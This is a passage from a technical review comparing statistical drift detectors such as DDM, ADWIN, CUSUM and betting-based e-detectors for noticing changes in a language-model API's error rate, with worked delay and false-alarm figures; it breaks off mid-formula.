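| DDM | 786 | 1,881 |
| EDDM | about 715 | about 7,150 |
| HDDM | 4,468 | 1,485 |
| RDDM | 429 | 1,143 |

**EDDM**, the Early Drift Detection Method (2006), measures the number of probes from one error to the next, with the aim of catching gradual changes sooner. It adds two standard deviations to the average distance between errors and stores the highest value of this sum so far (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026, *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*). It gives a warning when the current value falls below 95% of that maximum and an alarm when it falls below 90%. In the running example, the average distance between errors is 10 probes before the change and 6.7 after it.

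EDDM uses the same 90% threshold however much evidence there is, which is a weakness. It waits for 30 errors before it starts, but the average distance then still has a standard error of about 17%, so an unchanged model can easily cross the threshold by chance. This fits Khan and Sadaoui's description of EDDM as sensitive to noise and prone to false alarms. After thousands of errors, chance variation is small, but the distances recorded since the change must still make up about 35% of the total before EDDM raises an alarm. The delay therefore grows in proportion to the length of the history, which is worse than in DDM.

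EDDM's advantage on gradual changes is also in doubt. Khan and Sadaoui recommend it over DDM for changes that happen at a moderate pace, but in the gradual-drift trials of *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2017), EDDM had the longest delays of all the detectors.

**HDDM** replaces DDM's normal approximation with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded values is likely to stray from its expected value, whatever their distribution. Frías Blanco, del Campo Ávila and colleagues, in *Aprendiendo con detección de cambio online* (2014), choose a cut point in much the same way as DDM chooses its minimum. If there are *n* labels up to the cut and *m* after it, the alarm comes when the error rate over all *n* + *m* labels exceeds the rate over the first *n* by at least

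√( *m* ln(1/*α*) / (2*n*(*n* + *m*)) ),

with *α* = 0.001 for an alarm and 0.005 for a warning.

This threshold accounts for the weight of the old answers, so a longer stable history shortens HDDM's detection delay. In the running example, the delay falls towards about 1,380 probes as that history grows. But with fewer than about 1,380 stable probes, HDDM never detects the change on the expected path. The inequality must hold even for the most variable stream, one with 50% errors, so it is stricter than necessary for a model with a 10% error rate. *α* applies to a single comparison with a cut fixed in advance. HDDM chooses the cut from the data and tests again after every label, so *α* does not limit the false alarms of the whole monitor.

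Frías Blanco and colleagues also note that the same reasoning gives a test for falling errors, which would let an API tester detect improvements. A later paper, *Online and Non-Parametric Drift Detection Methods Based on Hoeffding’s Bounds* (Frías-Blanco, Campo-Ávila and colleagues, 2015), offers one version for abrupt changes, which uses plain averages, and another for gradual changes, which gives recent labels more weight.

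**RDDM**, the Reactive Drift Detection Method (2017), deals most directly with DDM's long memory. Barros, Santos and Barddal (2022), whose first author also led the work on RDDM, explain that the method discards old observations when a very long stable period reaches a set length, then recalculates DDM's statistics from the rest. It also turns a warning that lasts too long into an alarm. ADWIN instead discards old data when they disagree with newer data.

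RDDM's default settings suit streams much faster than those of most API monitors. According to Haug (2022), in *module change_detection.tornado.rddm*, RDDM shortens the history only after 40,000 observations, keeps the latest 7,000, and allows a warning to last for 1,400. At one probe an hour, the first shortening would come after four and a half years. The shorter delays in the table therefore come from RDDM's lower alarm level, 2.258 standard deviations instead of 3, and not from shortening the history. The lower level also causes more false alarms. In the experiments in *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, RDDM detected changes sooner than DDM and missed fewer, but raised more false alarms.

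A tester could set the limits much lower, for example by cutting the history to 1,000 probes whenever it reaches 4,000. With DDM's usual alarm level, the expected delay just after a cut would then be about 700 probes, however long the endpoint had been stable. But a series of small changes could go undetected, because each cut removes some of the older answers that would have revealed the total change.

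## ADWIN: a window that shrinks when its two halves disagree

ADWIN keeps a window of recent labels and looks for a point where the error rates before and after differ by more than chance would explain. If it finds one, it raises an alarm and discards old labels. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that users wouldn't have to guess how quickly their data would change. A fixed window of 10,000 probes gives a more precise error rate than one of 100 but reacts more slowly to a change. ADWIN's window grows while the error rate looks stable and shrinks after a change.

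### The rule and its two thresholds

After each new label, ADWIN does three things:

1. It adds the label to the window.
2. It splits the window into an older and a newer part at every possible point, and compares the difference between their error rates with a threshold *ε*.
3. If any split exceeds its threshold, it removes the oldest labels and tests again, until no split does.

The two parts can have very different sizes. Let *n*₀ be the number of labels in the older part, *n*₁ the number in the newer part, and *n* their sum. Bifet and Gavaldà's basic threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which HDDM also uses:

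*ε* = √( ½ (1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁) ln(4/*δ*′) ), with *δ*′ = *δ*/*n*.

The user chooses *δ*, the risk of a false alarm at a single step. ADWIN divides *δ* by *n* to account for the number of splits, since each split is another chance of a false alarm.

This threshold is the same whether a model errs on 1% of probes or on 50%, although the error rate varies much less by chance in the first case. The version that people use in practice takes the variance into account:

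*ε* = √( 2*σ*² (1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁) ln(2/*δ*′) ) + ⅔ (1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁) ln(2/*δ*′), with *δ*′ = *δ*/ln *n*.

Here *σ*² is the variance of all the labels in the window, which equals *p*(1 − *p*) for ones and zeros with an average of *p*. The square-root term comes from a normal approximation, and the second term raises the threshold when one part is too small for that approximation to work.

### Buckets instead of single labels

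Storing every label and testing every split would take memory and time proportional to the window's length. Bifet and Gavaldà's efficient version, ADWIN2, which most people now call ADWIN, groups the labels into buckets. Each new label starts in its own bucket. When there are too many buckets of one size, ADWIN merges the two oldest of that size into a bucket twice as large. It stores only a sum and a variance for each bucket, and tests only the splits that fall between buckets.

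Because bucket sizes double, the number of buckets grows with the logarithm of the window's length. With at most five buckets of each size, a window of 20,000 labels needs fewer than 60. This also leaves far fewer splits to test, which is why *δ*′ in the variance-based version is *δ* divided by ln *n* rather than *n*.

Grulich, Saitenmacher and colleagues found that the original program still spent about 98% of its running time testing splits, and they rewrote it for streams with millions of items a second (*Scalable Detection of Concept Drifts on Data Streams with Parallel Adaptive Windowing*). Even the original needed only microseconds per label, far less time than an API tester will spend waiting for the model's answer.

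To save more time, the Python library Menelaus by default tests only after every 32nd new label. This interval makes little difference in a fast stream, but at one probe an hour it can delay an alarm by more than a day. The library's other defaults include *δ* = 0.002 and five buckets of each size.

### What the theorem guarantees

Bifet and Gavaldà's theorem assumes that the labels are independent and lie between 0 and 1. It has two parts, which apply at every step:

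- If the true error rate has been constant throughout the window, the probability that ADWIN shrinks the window at that step is at most *δ*.
- If the true error rates of the two parts of some split differ by more than 2*ε*, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* ADWIN shrinks the window to the newer part or to something shorter.

The first part limits the risk at one step, so false alarms can still accumulate over a long run. The second part gives only a weak guarantee for small changes. In the running example, where the error rate rises from 10% to 15%, suppose 20,000 stable probes precede the change and *δ* is 0.002. With the Hoeffding threshold, the five-point difference exceeds 2*ε* only after about 62,000 further probes, or seven years at one an hour. ADWIN would normally raise an alarm long before that, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The proof also doesn't cover the variance-based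 threshold, which relies on an approximation.

The proof also has a gap, which Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021) point out in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*. It treats the length of the window as fixed, but the length depends on the same random labels that ADWIN is testing. They close the gap by requiring every possible window in a stream of *T* labels to have an average close to its true value. This needs a much smaller *δ* of 1/*T*³, about one in eight trillion for a stream of 20,000 probes. With this *δ*, the chance that ADWIN ever shrinks its window during a stable stream is at most 2/*T*, or one in 10,000 for that stream. Their version of ADWIN uses a slightly different threshold and discards the whole older part of the window at once.

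Komiyama and colleagues also prove that ADWIN's average stays close to the true error rate. If the rate changes abruptly *M* times, the total error over the stream is of order √(*MT*), ignoring logarithmic factors, however large or small the changes are. This bound is useful to someone who wants an up-to-date error rate. It is less useful to an auditor, because it can hold even when ADWIN misses a small change, since missing a change of half a percentage point makes the estimate wrong by at most that much.

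### How long the running example takes

On the expected path, the split at the change point is the easiest to detect, and ADWIN raises an alarm when the threshold for that split falls to five points. With 2,000 stable probes before the change, this happens 2,080 probes after it. At that point, *σ*² is 0.1097, 1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁ is 0.00098 and ln(2/*δ*′) is 9.03, so the two terms of the variance-based threshold, 4.41 and 0.59 points, add up to five. The table gives the delays for other histories, with *δ* = 0.002 and a test after every probe.

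| Stable probes before the change | Delay with the Hoeffding threshold | Delay with the variance-based threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | no alarm | no alarm |
| 2,000 | no alarm | 2,080 |
| 5,000 | 11,200 | 1,150 |
| 20,000 | 4,300 | 950 |

After the shorter history, ADWIN needs 2,080 probes to detect the change, or 87 days at one probe an hour, while DDM needs only 786. After the longer history, ADWIN needs 950 probes, or 40 days, about half of DDM's 1,881.

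A long history helps ADWIN because more old answers make the older average more precise, which lowers the threshold. Unlike in DDM, they don't dilute the newer average, because ADWIN keeps old and new answers apart. The benefit is limited because the newer average has random variation of its own. Even after 200,000 stable probes, the delay would be about 920 probes. With fewer than about 1,200 stable probes, the older average is so imprecise that ADWIN never raises an alarm on the expected path, however long the tester waits.

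These delays are long because the threshold is strict. When the alarm comes after 2,000 stable probes, the two error rates differ by 4.8 standard errors. A single comparison at the usual 5% level would need about two, but ADWIN has to allow for the many comparisons it makes after every probe.

ADWIN does much better when a model breaks down completely. In the example of a 16-hour fault after 2,000 stable probes, ADWIN would raise an alarm after 12 errors in a row, while DDM would need 30. If the software tests only every 32 probes, the alarm might come up to about 20 hours after the fault, because the 16 errors stay in the window for the next test. ADWIN could miss the fault if the next test came later than that.

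### What remains in the window after an alarm

After a small change, ADWIN removes only some of the old data at the first alarm. It stops as soon as no split exceeds its threshold, and dropping one bucket is enough when the difference has only just crossed that threshold. In the running example with 2,000 stable probes, the oldest bucket holds 512 labels at the time of the alarm, so almost 1,500 labels from the old model stay in the window. They cause a second alarm almost 4,000 probes after the change.

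A tester could easily mistake the second alarm for another update. The window's average is also misleading, because just after the first alarm it is about 13%, while the new model's true error rate is 15%. It would be safer to record where ADWIN split the window at the alarm, save the older data, and start a new detector on the labels after the split.

### Gradual changes

Bifet and Gavaldà also worked out what happens if the error rate rises steadily, by a small amount *b* with each probe. Wherever ADWIN splits a window of length *n*, the middles of the two parts are *n*/2 probes apart, so their average error rates differ by *bn*/2. The threshold is lowest for a split in the middle, where it is roughly proportional to 1/√*n*. The window therefore grows until *bn* is about as large as 1/√*n*, apart from constants and logarithms, which happens at a length proportional to

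*b*^(−2/3).

From then on, ADWIN drops old labels about as fast as new ones arrive. Komiyama and colleagues prove a result of the same order for their version.

Suppose the error rate starts at 10% and rises by one percentage point every 1,000 probes. With the variance-based threshold, the first alarm comes after about 7,450 probes, when the error rate has reached about 17.5%. If the error rate rose eight times more slowly, the window would grow to about four times that length before the alarm, but the error rate would have risen only about half as much. ADWIN can therefore detect a slow rise if it lasts long enough.

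ADWIN's record on gradual changes is mixed. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) reports that ADWIN detected 99.1% of slow gradual changes after an average of 27 observations, while DDM detected 90% after an average of 666. But ADWIN detected very little in *When to Retrain* (2026), which used its alarms to decide when to retrain a model. In one set of trials, the model also learned from every example, and ADWIN triggered no retraining in any of the 27 configurations with gradual drift. When the model didn't learn between retrainings, which is closer to an API customer's situation, ADWIN used only 30% of the available retrainings under gradual drift.

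The two results probably differ because the changes differed in size relative to the noise. No detector could reliably find a five-point change in an error rate after 27 probes, so the changes in the first study must have been much easier to detect. *When to Retrain* also objects that ADWIN tests whether the errors have provably changed, whereas a model's owner needs to know whether retraining is worth the cost. This objection doesn't apply to an auditor, who needs to know whether the errors have changed.

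### Improvements, refusals and other measurements

ADWIN detects improvements without a second detector because it tests the absolute difference between the two averages, as scikit-multiflow's manual page *skmultiflow.drift detection.ADWIN* describes. After 2,000 stable probes, it takes about 2,060 probes to detect a fall in the error rate from 15% to 10%, almost the same number as for the rise.

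ADWIN can monitor any measurement between 0 and 1, such as whether the model refused, not just whether its answer was right. If refusals rise from 2% to 6% after 20,000 stable probes, the alarm comes after about 510 more. ADWIN detects this change sooner than the larger five-point rise in errors because rare events have low variance, which lowers the threshold.

Response length also works if the tester sets a maximum, counts longer responses as equal to it, and divides every length by it. With a maximum of 2,000 characters, the drop that Chen and colleagues found in the length of GPT-4's answers about prime numbers would be from about 0.4 to almost zero. If the maximum is far above the usual length, ordinary responses all get values near zero, and the second term of the threshold, which doesn't shrink with the variance, can hide a real change.

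Since ADWIN compares only averages, it misses changes that leave the average the same. Tosi and Theobald, in *OPTWIN*, give an example with two sets of eight errors from a model that predicts numbers:

- three errors of 0.3, three of 0.7 and two of 0.5
- four errors of 0 and four of 1

Both sets of errors average 0.5, so ADWIN would raise no alarm, but the errors in the second set are much more spread out. The paper's detector, OPTWIN, tests for a change in the standard deviation as well as in the average.

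This can't happen in a stream of right-or-wrong labels, because the average of ones and zeros also determines their variance. It could happen with scores from a judge, for example if a model that used to write mediocre essays began writing excellent and terrible ones in equal numbers. A tester could catch this change by running a second ADWIN on the squared distance between each score and the old average. In the example above, the average squared distance rises from 0.03 to 0.25.

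OPTWIN also raised fewer false alarms than ADWIN in Tosi and Theobald's trials. Across seven kinds of artificial stream, ADWIN averaged 4.4 false alarms and a delay of 132 observations. The best version of OPTWIN averaged 0.2 false alarms and a delay of 121, while DDM averaged 0.7 false alarms and a delay of 569. Tosi and Theobald ran ADWIN and DDM with their default settings, so a stricter *δ* might have given ADWIN fewer false alarms but a longer delay.

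### Trials on language-model output

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) seems to report the only published experiment that ran ADWIN on the output of language models. GPT-4o mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each worked through 100-turn conversations in which they had to track things like a budget or the stock in several warehouses. Şenol made the questions harder partway through some conversations and tested whether five detectors, including DDM and ADWIN, could detect the change from the scores for each turn. The models stayed the same, so the experiment didn't test detection of a provider's update.

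ADWIN never raised an alarm, because the code left the variance term out of the threshold. Şenol repeated the affected analyses with a corrected version, and none of the conclusions changed. No detector run on a single conversation gave a reliable early warning across the three models.

This is weak evidence about a monitor that runs for months, since a stream of 100 labels is very short for ADWIN. With *δ* = 0.002 and a change exactly halfway through the stream, the variance-based threshold is about 64 points, so a model's accuracy would have to fall from 80% to about 16% for ADWIN to detect the change. Şenol chose thresholds differently and gave the detectors averages over 20 turns instead of single labels, but reached a similar conclusion by simulation. With a single conversation, the detectors caught a drop from 80% accuracy in at least 80% of runs only if the drop was about 50 points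 or more. Pooling 18 conversations reduced this to 10 points.

*Drift Detection for LLM Routing*, by a developer writing as praveenlavu, simulated a silent update, without a real model, by cutting a service's success rate from 85% to 25% after 300 steps. ADWIN raised an alarm about 18 steps later and cut its window from more than 300 observations to about a dozen. The variance-based formula gives a delay of about 25 steps on the expected path, so the result is plausible for a single run. But the simulated drop was twelve times as large as the change in the running example.

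praveenlavu advises against using ADWIN on services with fewer than 30 observations an hour. The hourly rate doesn't appear in the formula, though. A slower stream needs the same number of probes to detect a given change, and the tester has to decide whether that many hours is too long to wait.

Li's experiment with judges is the closest test on a real model change, but it didn't include ADWIN. Li tested another classical detector, Page–Hinkley, which adds up deviations from the running average. With its threshold set to limit false alarms, Page–Hinkley detected the switch to a slightly more lenient Gemini judge in only 8% of runs.

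## How often monitors raise false alarms, and tests that control it

In the same experiment, Li tried the usual industry method, a z-test repeated on a rolling window of recent scores. Among streams where the judge never changed, the z-test raised a false alarm in 75% of those built from chatbot answers and 67% of those built from summaries.

Any test with a fixed risk of error will eventually raise a false alarm if a tester repeats it often enough. Suppose the tester compares the total number of errors so far with the expected number, using a limit that carries a 5% risk of a false alarm for a single comparison. With ten evenly spaced comparisons, the risk of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and with 100 it is about 37%. The risk grows more slowly than it would with separate batches, because successive totals share most of their data, but it never stops growing. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues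 (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who keeps checking an ordinary p-value will eventually reject a true hypothesis with probability one.

### What ADWIN and DDM guarantee

ADWIN's theorem limits the risk of a false alarm only at each step, so with *δ* = 0.002 it allows an average of up to 20 false alarms in 10,000 steps. ADWIN should normally raise far fewer, because its threshold is strict (4.8 standard errors in the earlier example), but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. To lower the limit to an average of one false alarm in 10,000 steps, the tester must set *δ* to 0.0001. In the running example, this increases the detection delay after 20,000 stable probes from 950 probes to about 1,280.

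DDM, which doesn't correct for repeated checks, tends to raise its false alarms early, because the running error rate varies less as results accumulate. For an unchanged model, the risk of a false alarm between probes 100 and 1,000 is roughly the same as between probes 1,000 and 10,000. A DDM monitor that has raised no alarm for a year is unlikely to raise a false one the next day. But every alarm resets the detector, and the chance of a false alarm rises again.

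### Two benchmarks

In *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams*, Aguiar and Cano (2023) compared nine detectors on 2,760 artificial streams. A decision tree learned incrementally from each stream, and the detectors were told whether each of its predictions was right or wrong. The table gives results for seven of the detectors. The first column of numbers is for streams with no change, and the others are for streams with one change each.

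| Detector | False alarms per unchanged stream | Changes detected | Alarms that were correct | Mean delay, in examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | 2.7 | 5.5% | 1.8% | 2,168 |
| ADWIN | 3.8 | 34.5% | 7.4% | 2,192 |
| Page–Hinkley | 12.5 | 72.2% | 5.2% | 1,867 |
| RDDM | 28.0 | 26.0% | 0.9% | 2,027 |
| HDDM | 41.8 | 76.6% | 1.7% | 1,271 |
| ECDD | 905 | 36.5% | 0.03% | 235 |
| EDDM | 62,914 | 95.2% | less than 0.01% | 15 |

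DDM and ADWIN raised the fewest false alarms, but DDM also missed almost every change. EDDM's short delay is weak evidence that it detects changes quickly, because it raised alarms so often that one would soon follow any change. ADWIN had the highest share of correct alarms, but about 13 in 14 of its alarms were still false.

These counts probably overstate how often ADWIN would raise false alarms on an API. The tree's error rate could fall as the tree learned, and Aguiar and Cano note that some detectors raise alarms when a classifier improves. A fixed API model wouldn't cause such alarms.

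The other benchmark is closer to the API setting in this respect. Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?*, trained five kinds of classifier and never retrained them. They fed each classifier new data in batches and recorded which batches set off an alarm. They generated each of three artificial datasets ten times. When the change was abrupt, ADWIN detected it in the first changed batch every time and raised no false alarms, whichever classifier it monitored. DDM and EDDM missed every abrupt change.

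The results on real data were mixed. In the Australian electricity data, ADWIN raised its alarm in the right week, when a new rule allowed wholesale trading between states. DDM did the same with three of the classifiers, but with the other two it also raised an alarm for every unchanged week. In the airline data, the task was to predict delays, and the pattern changed at the weekend. With every classifier, ADWIN raised a false alarm on at least one of the two unchanged days.

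ADWIN's perfect score on the artificial data is weak evidence about a monitor that runs for a year, because each stream had only two unchanged batches. When the change was spread over 10,000 or 20,000 examples, the false-alarm rate of the error-rate detectors rose as high as 100%. If the data before the change were really the same, how gradual the later change was should not have affected that rate. The slow changes had probably already begun in batches that the study counted as unchanged, so some of these false alarms may have been early detections.

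### How many alarms would be real

Whether a tester should believe an alarm also depends on how often models really change. Monitoring of live endpoints, described in a later section, gives a rate of 0.86 real changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, a daily test with a 1% risk of a false alarm produces about 3.7 false alarms a year, and at most 19% of its alarms are real, even if it detects every real change. Lowering the daily risk to 0.1% reduces false alarms to about 0.37 a year, and up to 70% of alarms are then real.

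Watching more endpoints doesn't change these percentages, but it adds work. With 50 endpoints and a 1% daily risk of a false alarm on each, the tester would have to investigate more than 180 false alarms a year to find 43 real changes.

The calculation should count only changes that the monitor can detect. If only one change in four shifts the error rate enough to be detected, there are 0.215 detectable changes a year. At a daily false-alarm risk of 0.1%, the share of alarms caused by real changes then falls from 70% to 37%.

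The same reasoning gives a target for the average run length. At one probe an hour, an average run length of 10,000 probes means about 0.88 false alarms a year, so roughly half of all alarms would be real. For nine in ten to be real, the average run length would have to be about 92,000 probes. DDM and ADWIN have no setting that corresponds directly to such a target.

### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method that E. S. Page published in 1954. The tester chooses a normal error rate *p*₀ and a worse rate *p*₁ to look for. After each label, the detector updates a score:

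*S*ₙ = max(*S*ₙ₋₁, 0) + ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) if the answer is wrong,

*S*ₙ = max(*S*ₙ₋₁, 0) + ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)) if it is right.

CUSUM raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold *h*. In the running example, each wrong answer adds 0.405 and each right answer subtracts 0.057, so the score tends to fall at an error rate of 10% and rise at 15%. The max(*S*ₙ₋₁, 0) in the formula replaces a negative previous score with zero, which keeps a long run of good results from offsetting later errors. As a result, CUSUM, unlike DDM, doesn't become slower to detect a change as the stable history gets longer.

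Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, summarise the classical result: if *p*₀ and *p*₁ are known, no other rule with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay. A simple approximation to that delay is

ln(average run length) / information per observation,

where the information per observation is the average amount by which the score rises after the change,

*p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*₁) ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)).

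For a rise from 10% to 15%, this is 0.0122. With a run length of 10,000, the delay is 9.21/0.0122, or about 750 probes.

This figure is conservative because it uses a threshold of ln(10,000), which guarantees a run length of at least 10,000 but gives roughly a million in this example. If the threshold is instead set to give a run length of 10,000, it is about half as high and the delay falls to about 310 probes. The table compares CUSUM, with its threshold set this way, to the separate batches of 100 probes described earlier. The CUSUM delays come from a standard approximation.

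| Average run length, in probes | Delay with separate batches of 100 | Delay with CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 150 | 130 |
| 2,500 | 230 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 420 | 310 |
| 50,000 | 940 | 430 |

The batch delays assume that the change comes at the start of a batch, so CUSUM's real advantage is larger. Because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the run length, reducing false alarms adds fairly little delay. The run length of 92,000 that would make nine alarms in ten real gives a delay of about 480 probes, or 20 days at one probe an hour.

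CUSUM's delay of 310 probes is also much shorter than DDM's 786 or ADWIN's 2,080 after 2,000 stable probes, but only because the tester gave it both error rates. Below an error rate of about 12.4%, this CUSUM's score tends to fall, and it raises an alarm only when wrong answers happen to cluster. If the rate rises to 12% instead of 15%, for example, an alarm takes about 1,200 probes on average. This CUSUM also can't detect improvements, so the tester needs a second one for those. It quickly detects a complete breakdown, such as the 16-hour fault in the earlier example, because about a dozen wrong answers in a row are enough to raise an alarm.

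### ECDD

Ross and colleagues designed ECDD, a drift detector based on an exponentially weighted moving average, for streams with an unknown normal error rate. In their example, a detector raises five alarms in 500 observations. These could all be false if it typically raises a false alarm every 100 observations, but most are probably real if it does so only every 5,000. With many detectors, the user can't tell which is the case. Under the same settings, one rival method averaged 600 observations between false alarms on one dataset and 285 on another.

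ECDD keeps two estimates of the error rate. One is the plain average *p̂* of all labels so far. The other is a moving average that gives recent labels more weight:

*Z*ₜ = (1 − *λ*)*Z*ₜ₋₁ + *λX*ₜ,

where *X*ₜ is the latest label and Ross and colleagues recommend *λ* = 0.2. ECDD raises an alarm when *Z*ₜ exceeds *p̂* by more than *L* standard deviations of *Z*ₜ, where that standard deviation soon settles at

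√( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)*λ* / (2 − *λ*) ).

The limit *L* depends on both the error rate and the run length the tester wants. Ross and colleagues used simulations to find limits for run lengths of 100, 400 and 1,000, then fitted a formula for each run length. ECDD recalculates the limit after every label, as *p̂* changes, to keep the false-alarm rate steady.

The published formulas need checking before use. At an error rate of 10%, they give limits of 2.15, 3.36 and 1.91 for the three run lengths. A longer run length needs a higher limit, so the formula for 1,000 can't be right, and a tester would have to repeat the simulations. ECDD's settings may also explain part of its poor result in Aguiar and Cano's benchmark. The streams they plot have 100,000 examples. If the unchanged streams were as long, ECDD raised a false alarm about every 110 examples, which is close to the shortest run length the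 formulas cover.

Even with a correct limit, a run length of 1,000 is too short for most API monitors. A monitor that sends one probe an hour would raise almost nine false alarms a year, and only about 9% of its alarms would be real. ECDD's memory is also short, since the last ten labels carry 89% of the weight in *Z*ₜ. In the running example, the change raises the average of *Z*ₜ by only half its standard deviation, so it is hard to distinguish from noise. ECDD is better suited to sudden breakdowns. With the limit for a run length of 400, three wrong answers in a row can trigger an alarm.

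### Betting against the normal error rate

Newer methods treat monitoring as a bet. Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the model's error rate has risen from 10% to 15%. Every wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.15/0.10 = 1.5, and every right answer multiplies it by 0.85/0.90 ≈ 0.944. If the error rate is still 10%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is

0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944 = 1.

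The gambler's money is an example of an e-process, a quantity that never becomes negative and, if nothing has changed, has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the tester decides to stop. Ville's inequality (1939) guarantees that, if nothing has changed, the chance of an e-process ever reaching 1/*α* is at most *α*. To keep the risk of a false alarm to at most 5%, the tester raises an alarm when the money reaches 20 dollars. This limit holds however often the tester looks and however long the test runs. Li's monitor for changes of judge uses an e-process, and it raised a false alarm in 3% of the unchanged streams.

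The tester can also choose the next question after seeing the earlier results. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues do this to search for kinds of question on which a model's accuracy falls below a required level. Their auditor bets against one group of questions at a time and can switch groups at any point. In some audits, they reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations.

An e-process is a poor monitor if the model changes late, because the gambler in the example usually loses money while the error rate stays at 10%. If the rate is already 15% when the bet begins, the money reaches 20 dollars after about 245 probes. But after 2,000 probes at 10%, less than a billionth of a dollar is typically left, and reaching 20 dollars after a change to 15% takes about 2,000 more probes.

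### E-detectors

Shin and colleagues solve this problem by starting a new gambler, with a fresh dollar, at every probe. Whenever the model changes, one gambler has only just begun and has no losses to recover. The total money *M*ₙ is easy to update:

*M*ₙ = (*M*ₙ₋₁ + 1) × (multiplier for the latest answer).

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a classical alternative to CUSUM. CUSUM follows the richest gambler instead of the total.

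If nothing has changed, each gambler's expected wealth is at most one dollar, so the expected total after *n* probes is at most *n* dollars. An e-detector is any non-negative quantity whose expected value when the tester stops is at most the expected number of observations until then, again assuming no change. Shin and colleagues prove that raising an alarm when an e-detector reaches *b* gives an average run length of at least *b*.

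A long average run length doesn't rule out early false alarms. A rule that raises a false alarm at the first probe half the time and otherwise waits for 20,000 probes has an average run length of about 10,000. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that e-detectors avoid this problem. With a threshold of *b*, the chance of a false alarm within the first *t* probes is at most *t*/*b*. If *b* is 10,000, the chance over the first 1,000 probes is at most 10%. The bound also holds if the tester uses the results to decide when to stop monitoring, with *t* replaced by the expected stopping time. Ramdas also proves the converse, that any rule that meets this bound for every way of stopping is equivalent to an e-detector with a threshold.

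An e-detector gives a weaker guarantee than a single e-process, because it may be certain to raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. In return, a long stable history doesn't delay the alarm when the model does change.

Shin and colleagues' method doesn't require a full statistical model of the data. They demonstrated it on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's points difference in each game from 2010 to 2018. They treated an average of −1 or less as normal, looked for an average above 1, and assumed only that no difference exceeded 80 points. With a guaranteed run length of 1,000 games, the detector raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. An API tester could apply the same method to a judge's scores, which also have a fixed range.

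The observations don't have to be independent either. In the betting example, the chance of an error before the change, given all the earlier answers, only has to stay at or below 10%. Faulty servers can violate this condition by producing errors in clusters. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that companies should monitor language models in use much as factories monitor production, but warns that successive interactions depend on one another. For instance, users adapt to earlier answers, and the documents a model searches can change. Probes drawn at random from a fixed pool avoid these two problems.

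### When the normal error rate is an estimate

These guarantees assume that the tester knows the normal error rate, but in practice the tester has to estimate it. With 1,000 baseline probes and an error rate near 10%, the estimate has a standard error of about one percentage point. Suppose a tester estimates 10% and sets CUSUM for a run length of 10,000. The run length is only about 3,000 if the true rate is 11%, and about 1,200 if it is 12%.

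One solution is to allow a range of normal rates. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), e-detectors require the user to specify in advance two non-overlapping sets of possibilities, one for before the change and one for after. The tester could treat any rate up to 12% as normal and still look for a rate of 15%. The run length is then at least 10,000 for every rate in the normal range, but the delay rises from about 310 probes to 690. Collecting more baseline probes would allow a narrower range and a shorter delay.

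The same survey also describes backward confidence sequences, which don't require knowing the normal error rate in advance. The detector calculates one range of plausible error rates by working forwards from the first answer and another by working backwards from the latest. It raises an alarm if the two ranges don't overlap.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, replace the unknown normal average with the average of a calibration set collected before monitoring begins. They prove that the run length reaches its target as the calibration set grows without limit. In their experiments, 30 examples were enough.

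Thirty calibration probes would be far too few for the running example. The error rate in 30 probes has a standard error of 5.5 percentage points, so an unlucky calibration set could make an unchanged model look five points worse. The artificial changes in the study were much larger. For example, in a stream of restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned the restaurant's ambience rose from 52% to 88%.

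Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues also tested monitors on a known update to an AI scribe, which drafts clinical notes for doctors to edit at the University of California, San Francisco. They built streams from rheumatology notes written in the 60 days before and after the update. Monitors that learned from the data what to look for detected the update faster than monitors with a fixed measure. One version used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the notes. The answers indicated that doctors less often had to restructure a draft or remove irrelevant material after the update, which matched what many of the rheumatologists reported.

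A tester can also set the alarm threshold from past data. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents, whose tasks involve many steps. It estimates how much more likely a sequence of scores is in a failed run than in a successful one. Because this ratio is an estimate, the usual threshold of 1/*α* does not guarantee a false-alarm risk of at most *α*. The method instead sets the threshold from the highest ratio reached in each of a set of successful runs. It needs at least 59 successful runs to keep the false-alarm risk below 5% with 95% confidence. In API monitoring, one run would correspond to a whole period without a change, so most testers would have to simulate the 59 periods from recorded answers.

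### An auditing test for changes in behaviour

Richter, He and colleagues (2024) applied betting directly to language models in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. They suggest, for example, that a regulator who has approved a model could later use the test to check through an API that the company still serves the same one. The test sends each prompt to both the approved model and the current one, and a scoring program rates a chosen behaviour, such as toxicity, from 0 to 1.

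A small neural network, trained on the earlier pairs of scores, decides how to bet on the next pair. If *b* is the approved model's score, *b*′ the current model's score and *φ* the network's output, the pair multiplies the money by

(1 + *φ*(*b*) − *φ*(*b*′)) / exp(*ε*).

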